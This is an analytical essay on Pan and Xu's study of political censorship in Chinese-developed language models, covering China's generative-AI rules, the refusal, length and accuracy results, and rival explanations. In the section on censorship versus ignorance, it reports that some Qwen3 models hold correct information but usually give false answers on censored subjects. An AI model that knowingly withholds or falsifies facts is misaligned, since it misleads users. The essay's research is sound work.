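# Pan and Xu's Study of Political Censorship in Chinese Language Models

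## The study, the Chinese rules behind it and how the models were tested

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked nine large language models, four developed in China and five in the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and the answers they gave were on average shorter and less accurate.

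A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns language and facts from its training data, a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Its developers then use post-training to shape how it behaves, including its tone, how closely it follows instructions and which questions it declines. A government can try to limit a model's answers by intervening at either stage, or by having the company filter questions and answers while people use the model. Pan and Xu set out to measure bias that comes from the state, whereas most earlier research on bias in language models concerned prejudices that models absorb from society.

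Pan works in Stanford's communication department and Xu in Princeton's politics department. According to the paper's supporting information, they wrote the questions in June 2023. They tested seven of the models in 2023 and the other two in 2025, so most of the data describe chatbots from the first year after ChatGPT's release. The journal *PNAS Nexus* received the paper on 25 February 2025, accepted it on 17 December 2025 and published it on 17 February 2026.

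### Censorship by delegation

Pan and Xu call censorship the selective exclusion of information, and then narrow the term to "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". A chatbot may decline to discuss Tibet because the law requires it to, because its training data held little about Tibet, or because its maker thinks politics is bad for business. The refusal looks the same from outside in each case, so Pan and Xu argue separately, and with some caution, that the refusals they observed are censorship in the narrower sense.

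Their definition fits the way China polices its internet. Companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the paper misnames the "Cybersecurity Administration", oversees the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Delegating enforcement spares the state a good deal of work, and it leaves each company to guess what is prohibited, with penalties for allowing too much.

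China extended the arrangement to chatbots with the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC's April draft would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, but scholars and companies, including Baidu, persuaded the regulators to relax this requirement. The final version kept the restrictions on political content, but its Article 7 only requires providers to take effective measures to improve those four qualities in their training data.

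Those restrictions are in Article 4, which requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion or the overturn of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The article names no events or people, so a provider has to work out for itself that a question about Tiananmen might fall under it. Article 9 makes providers responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models write. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities.

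Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Pan and Xu describe the rules as requiring government approval of all Chinese models before release, which is broader than the text. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, and Article 17 sets no deadline. In practice, registration is mandatory before public launch, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. Companies registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and CEIAS puts the total at 611 by November 2025.

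Article 21 bases penalties on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise a company publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Violations can also lead to criminal liability.

The CAC's specialised teams have audited how models respond to politically sensitive queries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology", which Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) announced as a three-month effort in two phases. The regulator had removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or irregular information by 20 June, Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over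 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*.

The campaign aimed mainly at deepfakes, cloned voices and unlabelled AI content, and politics was a small part of it. But in an account of the work in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC said that BaiChuan's developer had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had improved how accurately their systems block "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This is fairly direct evidence that the regulator gets companies to change their models, but the BaiChuan answers in the study date from two years earlier, so it is not evidence about them.

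Enforcement has since targeted the models more directly. A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 covers registration, safety review and the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists DeepSeek and Zhipu, which develops ChatGLM, among the firms in the first-phase results that the CAC announced in July.

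### What the security assessment tests

Article 17 mentions a security assessment but does not describe it. The details are in a technical standard. The current version is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It replaced a February 2024 document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu and DeepSeek, which made two of the models in the study, helped draft it.

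The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, and the first group repeats the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word. A provider should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from a bank it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those from a bank it ought to answer.

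Under the Interim Measures alone, a cautious company could have its model refuse to discuss politics at all without legal penalty. The standard's limit on over-refusal prevents this, at least on paper, because the questions a model ought to answer must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that meets both thresholds therefore has to refuse selectively. But CEIAS points out that the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model can stay under 5% and still refuse innocent questions close to a sensitive subject.

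It is unclear how binding the numbers are. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but the keyword library and the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry, while CEIAS treats the thresholds as conditions for approval. The numbers cannot explain how BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot behaved in 2023, before either version of the standard existed. Of the four Chinese models in the study, only DeepSeek came after the 2024 document.

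### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu chose widely used models that accept both Simplified Chinese and English.

| Model | Developer | Tested | Prompts in | Temperature settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | Baichuan | 2023 | Chinese, English | 0.3 |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu and Tsinghua University | 2023 | Chinese, English | 0.8 |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 2023 | Chinese | 0.01, 0.95, 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 2025 | Chinese, English | 0, 0.7 |
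| Llama2 | Meta | 2023 | Chinese, English | 0.6 |
| Llama2-uncensored | Outside developers, from Meta's model | 2023 | Chinese, English | 1.0 |
| GPT3.5 | OpenAI | 2023 | Chinese, English | 0, 0.7 |
| GPT4 | OpenAI | 2023 | Chinese, English | 0, 0.7 |
| GPT4o | OpenAI | 2025 | Chinese, English | 0, 0.7 |

Pan and Xu call the first four "China models" and the rest "non-China models". The Llama models sometimes replied in English to a Chinese prompt, so Pan and Xu translated those replies into Chinese to compare them with the others.

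Pan and Xu sent the questions through each model's API, which lets programs query a model without the consumer app. This method misses some of the censorship that users in China encounter. When Pan and Xu tried the systems by hand, they found censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers. On Ernie Bot, for instance, certain prompts brought up a suggestion to change the topic, and the conversation then vanished from the user's history. Testing through an API also doesn't isolate the model from any added filter. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes two likely layers of control in registered chatbots, post-training towards official values and a keyword filter on top, and a refusal through an API could come from either. The Interim Measures also cover API access, since Article 22 counts a company that offers it as a service provider.

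Every question has the same plain form: "Please tell me about" some person, event, organisation or law. The subjects come from three sources, very unequal in size:

- 14 concern events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, as Pan had documented in earlier work with Gary King and Margaret Roberts. One asks about the death of Qian Yunhui, a village leader in Zhejiang.
- 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022. The question about the journalist Gao Yu is one of them.
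- 74 come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually, before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is on this list.

For 88 of the questions, there is a record of censors targeting the subject. The sensitivity of the 57 questions from Human Rights Watch is an assumption, though usually a safe one.

Pan and Xu wrote the questions in Chinese and translated them into English, and the two versions do not always have the same tone. The Chinese prompt about 1989 is a request for the basic facts of "the June Fourth incident", while the English one is about the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". The English list uses the term "Great Chinese Famine", while the Chinese list uses the official euphemism, "three years of difficulty". These differences in wording could affect comparisons between a model's Chinese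 and English answers.

The study classes 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. Their topics are open to public discussion in China, at least from the official viewpoint, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the law against domestic violence. Pan and Xu chose them by their own judgement, leaving out dissidents and acts of repression, and then searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored search engine, to make sure that information was available. Some of the choices are debatable. The list includes Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, but not the Kuomintang. It also includes the famine but not the Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine. These choices matter because Pan and Xu later use the 30 questions to test rival explanations of the gap.

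For each model, Pan and Xu opened 100 separate conversations and asked every question once in each, in random order. This produced 14,500 answers per model at a given setting, except for Ernie Bot, for which they could not obtain all 100 conversations. The random order keeps any influence of earlier questions from always affecting the same later ones.

Pan and Xu repeated the questions because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. How much the answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. At every step the model gives a score to each possible next piece of text, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature widens the differences, so the software nearly always picks the highest-scoring piece, while a high temperature makes it pick lower-scoring pieces more often. At 0 it always picks the highest-scoring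 piece, and repeated runs are almost identical. They used the recommended defaults and ran five of the models at more than one temperature, and the refusal rates hardly changed.

### Scoring the answers

The study defines a refusal as either no answer at all, which was rare, or a short reply saying that the model cannot answer. Human annotators first read through the output to find typical refusal phrases, which Pan and Xu used to build a rule. Under this rule, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a Chinese phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" and is no longer than 100 characters. The length limit keeps the rule from catching replies that apologise and then give a full answer. The rule agrees with human and machine judgements in over 90% of cases.

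Pan and Xu measured the length of a response by the number of characters the user sees. They excluded the chain of reasoning that some models write before they answer.

Pan and Xu deliberately used a coarse measure of accuracy that identifies only completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that fail to convey the key components of the correct one. They compared each answer with a benchmark answer in Chinese, a method that matches human judgement 83% of the time. They excluded the Llama models from this comparison because translating their English replies could have introduced errors.

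A correct answer to "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu" has to state that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. If a model replies in twenty characters that it is sorry and cannot discuss this, the reply is counted as a refusal because it is short and contains a keyword. It also lowers the model's average response length. A refusal is evidently not counted as inaccurate too, since BaiChuan refused about 60% of all prompts but its rate of complete inaccuracy is only about 8%.

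Suppose the model writes 250 characters on her career in journalism and leaves out the arrest. The answer is not a refusal and its length is normal, so only the accuracy measure can detect the omission. It probably does, since Pan and Xu list omitting key information as one form of complete inaccuracy. This is not certain, because the answer gets one of the two components right, although the prompt had already supplied that one by calling her a reporter. The method and human judges disagree on about one answer in six, so small differences between models on this measure deserve little weight.

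A third model might report the arrest and present it as the proper punishment of a criminal. This would be state-aligned framing, in which a fluent reply advances the government's account. If the reply included the key facts, it would pass all three tests, so the study would not detect the framing.

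## What the models refused, and how long and accurate their answers were

On the Chinese-language questions, each of the four China models refused more often than any of the five non-China models, and three of them refused far more often. The evidence for a difference in length and accuracy is weaker. Some China models wrote longer answers than some of the American ones, and two of the four gave completely inaccurate answers about as often as the GPT models.

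Most of the figures below come from a regression in Pan and Xu's supporting information. The regression has one observation per question for each model and temperature setting. Its baseline is the average for GPT3.5 at temperature 0, and each other model's average is that baseline plus the model's estimated difference from it. For example, BaiChuan's responses were 341.5 characters shorter than GPT3.5's average of 513.4, so they averaged 172. The lengths that exclude refusals come from a separate chart. A range means that results differed between temperature settings.

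| Model | Refused (%) | Average length (characters) | Average length without refusals | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2 | 172 | 337 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek | 36.5 | 265–279 | 386–425 | 21.5–22.6 |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7–32.0 | 180–184 | 244–251 | 17.7 |
| ChatGLM | 9.9 | 422 | 447 | 8.6 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2.8 | 319 | 328 | not measured |
| GPT4 | 1.6–2.4 | 377–387 | 382–390 | 10.0–10.7 |
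| Llama2 | 1.3 | 315 | 318 | not measured |
| GPT4o | 0–0.1 | 965–998 | 965–998 | 7.8–8.0 |
| GPT3.5 | 0 | 513–518 | 513–518 | 6.2–7.1 |

### Refusals

BaiChuan refused three times in five, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot about one time in three, and ChatGLM one time in ten. All four rates differ significantly from GPT3.5's rate of zero, while those of the other non-Chinese models do not. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 30 to 60 points, and even ChatGLM's gap is nearly three standard errors. ChatGLM's rate is still closer to those of the American models than to those of the other Chinese models. In one refusal, it apologised and wrote that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information".

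Pan and Xu sorted the questions into eight topics. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen protests. Next, in descending order, were ethnic issues involving Uyghurs and Tibetans, protests and civic association, religion, sovereignty (which covers Taiwan and Hong Kong), and freedom of expression. It seldom refused questions about historical events or Chinese leaders and policies. Refusal rates for the other China models followed much the same order.

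The choice of questions partly explains this ranking. Of the 17 questions on leaders and policies, 12 are on the list of less-sensitive questions, while none of the 12 on democratic movements or the 23 on ethnic issues are. The low refusal rate for history is more informative, because five of the seven historical questions, including those on the Cultural Revolution and the Great Leap Forward, are not on that list. The models still answered the historical questions most of the time, so they did not simply refuse whatever reflects badly on the Communist Party. The mix of topics also affects the overall refusal rates. BaiChuan refused 60% of a list heavy with dissidents, protests and Hong Kong politics, and someone asking it ordinary questions about China would have met far fewer refusals.

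The ranking resembles what Pan found with King and Roberts on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could help people act together. It doesn't prove that the models follow the same logic, because a question about Tiananmen differs from one about Xi Jinping in many ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested some of these differences separately on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion, whether the activity supported or opposed the government, and whether it took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place.

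In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 24% to 54%. The models also refused 86% of requests set in China but only 24% of otherwise identical requests set abroad. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, but the effect of the setting fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 23% of requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Liu and colleagues asked for help with tasks, whereas Pan and Xu asked for information, so the rates are not comparable between the studies. But the experiment makes it more likely that protests and democratic movements are near the top of BaiChuan's list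 partly because they involve collective action.

A count of refusals misses replies that avoid the question without declining it. In Liu and colleagues' Chinese-language test, 23% of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as a suggestion to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. The setting had less effect on refusals in Chinese than in English, but much of that difference may be due to the models deflecting instead of refusing. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the effect in Chinese grew but was still smaller than in English.

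The problem is even greater for some small open models. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people review Chinese-language answers to 32 sensitive questions from each of four models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused none, but the reviewers judged 94% of its answers to be propaganda and only 3% to be accurate. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B refused 12% and answered 88% accurately, so refusal rates alone would make Qwen2.5-7B look like the less censored of the two. GLM-4-9B's result fits ChatGLM's position in Pan and Xu's results, since Zhipu develops both models.

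### Length

Because refusals lower a model's average answer length, Pan and Xu recalculated the averages without refusals and found that the China models still wrote less. The finding is correct but depends heavily on GPT4o.

The China models wrote an average of 262 characters per response and the non-China models 502, counting every model equally after averaging across its temperature settings. Without refusals, the averages are 359 and 506, and the gap falls from 240 characters to 147. Leaving out GPT4o as well lowers the non-China average to 387 and the gap to 28. ChatGLM's answers, at 447 characters, are longer than those of GPT4 and both Llama models. DeepSeek's are about as long as GPT4's or longer, and BaiChuan's are slightly longer than those of the Llama models. Only Ernie Bot's answers, at around 250 characters, are shorter than those of every American model.

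One reason to keep GPT4o in the comparison is that it is the only non-China model from 2025, which makes it the natural counterpart to DeepSeek. Its answers are more than twice as long as DeepSeek's, but it also wrote far more than any other model on the less-sensitive questions, so much of its length is probably due to style. The Llama figures are also uncertain because some of them measure English answers translated into Chinese.

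Length is an indirect sign of censorship, since a long answer can still leave out the main fact. When refusals are excluded from the average, the length results provide little further evidence of censorship by BaiChuan, ChatGLM or DeepSeek. Ernie Bot's answers are short enough to suggest that it left things out, and its accuracy results suggest the same.

### Accuracy

DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, and Ernie Bot was next with about 18%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were between 8% and 9%, slightly below GPT4. In their supporting text, Pan and Xu describe China models in general as significantly less accurate than GPT3.5, but in their regression this is true only of DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. BaiChuan and ChatGLM are 2.2 and 2.5 points above GPT3.5, and both differences are less than one standard error.

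The regression may not be precise enough to detect small differences. It treats each model's results as a separate sample, although every model received the same questions. Comparing the models question by question would probably be more precise. The regression also leaves most of the variation in inaccuracy unexplained, because differences between models account for less than 4% of it, compared with about 30% of the variation in refusals and 65% in length. The rest is variation between questions, so whether an answer was completely wrong depended much more on the question than on the model.

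BaiChuan's low inaccuracy rate is probably misleading. A model that refuses 60% of the time has fewer chances to be wrong, which lowers its inaccuracy rate if refusals count in the denominator. Pan and Xu do not specify the denominator, but their regression suggests that it includes refusals. If it did not, questions that a model always refused would have no inaccuracy rate and would drop out of the regression, but Pan and Xu report all 145 observations for every model. This includes DeepSeek, which must have refused dozens of questions in all or almost all of the 100 conversations, because its refusal rate was 36.5% and it gives nearly the same response every time at temperature 0.

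On this reading, BaiChuan answered 39.8% of the prompts and gave completely inaccurate answers to 8.3% of all prompts, so about 21% of its answers were completely inaccurate. The same calculation gives about 10% for ChatGLM, 26% for Ernie Bot, 34% to 36% for DeepSeek, and 6% to 11% for the GPT models. These percentages are inferred from the regression, and Pan and Xu do not report them. BaiChuan's figure may make it look more accurate than it is, because it refused many of the most sensitive questions.

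Combining the two measures, on the same assumption, gives the share of responses that were neither refusals nor completely inaccurate. This was about 31% for BaiChuan, 41% to 42% for DeepSeek, 50% for Ernie Bot, 81% for ChatGLM and 88% to 94% for the GPT models. These figures support a general gap better than the accuracy results alone, though ChatGLM is again much closer to the GPT models than to BaiChuan.

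### Censorship or ignorance

Pan and Xu found three kinds of completely inaccurate answer, which they call refutation, avoidance and fabrication. They give an example of each but do not report how common each was.

In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a China model replied that there was "no official information in China" identifying him as one. It added that China is a country ruled by law and that everyone should safeguard national security and social stability, then asked for more context. Pan and Xu's rule treats this reply as an answer because it contains none of the refusal phrases they list, though a reader would probably call it a refusal.

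Avoidance means leaving out the main facts. A China model asked about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. It wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" to "create a clean space". A lack of information is unlikely to explain the omission, since the Great Firewall is so well known, but the model could have picked up the official phrasing from its training data without anyone training it to avoid the subject.

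The example of fabrication is harder to interpret. The question described Liu Xiaobo as a Nobel Peace Prize winner. He had called for political reform and an end to one-party rule, and the government imprisoned him. A China model replied that he was "a Japanese scientist" known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology and international politics.

This could result from censorship, if post-training had taught the model to avoid the true account and it produced something else instead. It could also be an ordinary hallucination, a plausible but false statement that a model generates when it knows little about a subject. Chinese websites have removed so much about Liu that a model trained mainly on them might know almost nothing about him. The state would then still bear some responsibility for the error, but the error would not meet Pan and Xu's definition of censorship, which requires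 the developer to have restricted the model's answers. Pan and Xu acknowledge in a note that completely inaccurate answers can come from hallucination as well as filtering, but in their main text they treat such answers as a sign of censorship.

The refusal measure has a similar problem, because it includes "I do not know" among its refusal phrases and so counts a short, honest admission of ignorance as a refusal. This matters most for obscure subjects, such as a 2013 protest in Pantu, a village in Xiamen. A model that says it has no information about the protest counts as refusing, while one that invents a plausible story does not. GPT3.5's refusal rate of zero may therefore be partly due to guessing. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for refusals about Tiananmen or the Dalai Lama.

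Frank's results show why a wrong answer by itself is poor evidence of censorship. Reviewers found factual errors in 34% of the Chinese-language answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and in 22% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. But they found errors in 19% of the answers from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which suggests that small models get many of these facts wrong regardless of where the models were made. The reviewers agreed only moderately about what counted as a factual error.

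Better evidence comes from a model that answers correctly under some conditions and withholds the answer under others. Frank found that Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Because the model could answer those questions in English, a lack of information cannot explain its refusals in Chinese.

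Researchers can run the same test within one language by asking a question repeatedly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored subjects, ten times each. The models often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. They evidently had the correct information but usually did not give it. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong but did not always refuse, so the result does not show what share of all false answers comes from suppression. It also does not show what information BaiChuan or Ernie Bot had in 2023.

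Pan and Xu's data could be used for a similar check, at least for models run at a temperature high enough for the repeated responses to vary. If the model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist correctly described him as a dissident in other conversations, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the error. If it never did, the cause could be either ignorance or consistent suppression.

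## Competing explanations for the gap

BaiChuan and GPT4 differ in much more than the laws their developers must obey. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that a model's region of origin affects its training data, supported languages and moderation policies, and that outsiders have trouble separating these influences. Comparing China models with non-China models measures their combined effect.

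Pan and Xu conjecture that Chinese companies deliberately restrict answers on sensitive topics to comply with the state. There is a good case for this even without their tests. The Interim Measures make providers responsible for what their models write, which the regulator checks. Refusals also look like something developers added. Text from newspapers and web pages seldom includes an apology and a refusal to discuss a subject, so a model's refusals more likely come from post-training or a separate filter.

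The main rival explanation is training data. Censors have spent decades deleting material from the Chinese internet, especially about collective action, while state media have published official accounts of other subjects. Even if no one told a company to censor its model, training on that text could produce a chatbot that has no information about the Pantu protest and describes the Great Firewall in official language.

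The gap may also have little to do with Chinese politics. Some developers make their models more cautious than others, and Pan and Xu may have happened to compare cautious Chinese models with permissive American ones. The refusal rates of two Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, differ by 50 percentage points, so country of origin is not the only factor. Pan and Xu consider two related possibilities, that Chinese companies serve a market with different demands and that they have less money, expertise and computing power.

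### English and Chinese questions

Pan and Xu's first test compares each model's refusals in the two languages. They reasoned that if Chinese training text caused the gap, a model should refuse more often when the question is in Chinese. They found that models generally do, but the difference between languages within a model is much smaller than the difference between China and non-China models. (Their abstract reports the language difference for "all models", which can't be strictly true, because GPT3.5 never refused in Chinese.) They conclude that training data cannot account for the whole gap.

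The test covers only three of the four China models, since Pan and Xu did not put the English questions to Ernie Bot. The translations are also uneven. Several questions are milder in Chinese, including those on the famine and on 1989. Another is about China's "internet commentators" in Chinese but the "50 Cent Party" in English, a derisive name for people paid to post in the government's favour. The "1959 disturbances" in Tibetan areas become an "uprising" in English. The milder Chinese wording may have made refusals less likely and so hidden part of the language difference. But a few questions are more provocative in Chinese. One is about how the government treats Tibetans who travel to India for the Dalai Lama's teachings, and the English version doesn't mention him. Most of the 145 pairs match closely, so I would not expect better translations to overturn the result.

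A bigger problem is that comparing a model's Chinese and English answers may not separate the effects of training data from those of compliance. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 refused only in Chinese, which suggests that a company can train refusals into one language and not another. A difference between languages may therefore come from compliance. A small difference counts against the training-data explanation only if Chinese text has little effect on a model's English answers.

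### What censored text does to a model

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that assumption in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper that combines six studies. In one, they searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for documents that share five-word sequences with Chinese media that the state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, but the share reached 24% among those that mention political leaders or institutions. Commercial models have evidently trained on such material too. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web.

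The researchers then further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and described Chinese socialism as a form of democracy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the retrained model gave that answer after 64,000 documents. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, so Pan and Xu's language comparison may capture only part of the effect of training data.

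This experiment is the best causal evidence for the training-data explanation because the researchers changed the data and kept the model the same. They note in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same text would have scattered through ordinary training data.

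The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. On the website solomonmg, co-author Solomon Messing reports a similar pattern in newer models. He also used another language model to rate how favourable nine of these models' answers about China were, and ranked them by the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, and some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Something about DeepSeek's origin therefore matters beyond the language of the question, which could be either the mix of its training data or its post-training.

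All of this evidence concerns how favourable an answer is, which Pan and Xu did not measure. The retrained Llama answered questions about autocracy fluently, with state-aligned framing, and did not start refusing them. Training data is a plausible source of the evasive answer about internet censorship that Pan and Xu quote, but the experiment gives no reason to think that training data produces refusals, where the gap between China and non-China models is clearest.

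Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, come closer to testing refusals. They studied seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, none of which has to satisfy the CAC. They asked the same questions in Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only the script differs, which avoids most of Pan and Xu's translation problem. The questions covered 582 censored keywords, 500 dissidents and 65 other sensitive subjects, with 491 harmless nouns as a control, and they asked each one ten times.

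They report censorship bias in every model, mostly in tone and content. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described festivals and dances and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. In Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. But their standard is generous, since a model counts as biased if it differs significantly on any one of several measures, and a difference in refusals counts in either direction. When they questioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chinese, the two measures that showed bias also differed for the harmless nouns. The evidence of bias in Claude was cleaner when they asked in English for an answer in Chinese.

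The refusal counts fit poorly with the training-data explanation. If censored text taught models to refuse, they should refuse more often in Simplified characters, but the seven models refused 7,850 times in Simplified and 9,835 times in Traditional. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and without it the totals are nearly equal, at 5,185 and 5,443. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about what these models trained on, and that cultural differences or the amount of text in each script could also affect the results. Chinese developers probably use a larger share of mainland text, so its effect on their models could be stronger. Still, in these American models, censored text seems to have affected tone much more than how often they refused to answer.

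### The less-sensitive questions

In their second test, Pan and Xu looked at the 30 less-sensitive questions separately. If Chinese models refused more because of their general training data, their market or their technical limits, the gap should be about as large on these questions as on the full list. It was much smaller, because the Chinese models refused far less often. The American models refused so rarely on the full list that their refusal rate could hardly fall.

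Answer lengths support the same conclusion. The table gives average lengths in characters, calculated from two charts in Pan and Xu's supporting information and averaged across temperature settings. Both charts leave out refusals, according to their captions.

| Model | All 145 questions | 30 less-sensitive questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 406 | 591 | 46% |
| Ernie Bot | 247 | 322 | 30% |
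| BaiChuan | 337 | 422 | 25% |
| GPT4o | 982 | 1,114 | 13% |
| GPT4 | 386 | 415 | 7% |
| GPT3.5 | 516 | 546 | 6% |
| ChatGLM | 447 | 457 | 2% |
| Llama2 | 318 | 322 | 1% |
| Llama2-uncensored | 328 | 331 | 1% |

Comparing each model with itself removes the differences in style that made the comparison between models hard to interpret. DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and BaiChuan all wrote much more on safer subjects, and no American model's answers changed nearly as much in length. ChatGLM behaved like the American models, as it did on refusals.

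The test is good evidence against uniform caution, because a model that was only cautious or weak would not answer so much more readily when asked about Xi Jinping and the charity law. It is weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because a company that avoids controversy to protect its business would also have its model avoid discussing dissidents and answer questions about legislation.

It also does not separate compliance from training data. Baidu covers all 30 of these topics, so they are probably also well represented in Chinese training data, and a model that merely reproduced that data would do better on them too. Many of the 30 are famous, such as Mao Zedong, Taiwan and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while the other 115 include village protests and the demolition of a monastery in Sichuan. Sensitivity, censorship of the source text and obscurity tend to go together on this list.

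### ChatGLM and the date of the rules

The third piece of evidence is timing. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the China models released afterwards. The non-China models differ little between the two periods. This is what one would expect if the rules had made companies stricter.

But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins may explain its openness. A later model from the same developer, GLM-4-9B, also refused few of Frank's questions. This suggests that the developer may matter more than the release date, though GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese are some evidence against this.

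The date does not cleanly separate unregulated models from regulated ones either. Chinese companies were already responsible for censoring their platforms, and the CAC had published its draft rules for chatbots in April. Before the rules applied, ChatGLM's refusal rate was already 10%, several times that of any American model. Among the later models, refusals do not rise steadily with regulation. DeepSeek, the only one to follow the 2024 technical standard, refused less often than BaiChuan had in 2023. That could be because the standard also penalises excessive refusal, but if regulation can explain both more refusals and fewer, neither result gives much support to the idea that it caused the gap.

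Pan and Xu say that the ChatGLM pattern does not identify a cause. They describe the whole study as observational and cross-sectional, and write that it "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulatory pressure and the models' behaviour. They also accept that training data, engineering choices and general model tendencies may each explain part of the gap. The paper's significance statement says that technological limitations and market preferences do not explain the higher censorship, but the tests support only the abstract's weaker claim that these factors cannot *fully* explain it.

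### Caution and the choice of models

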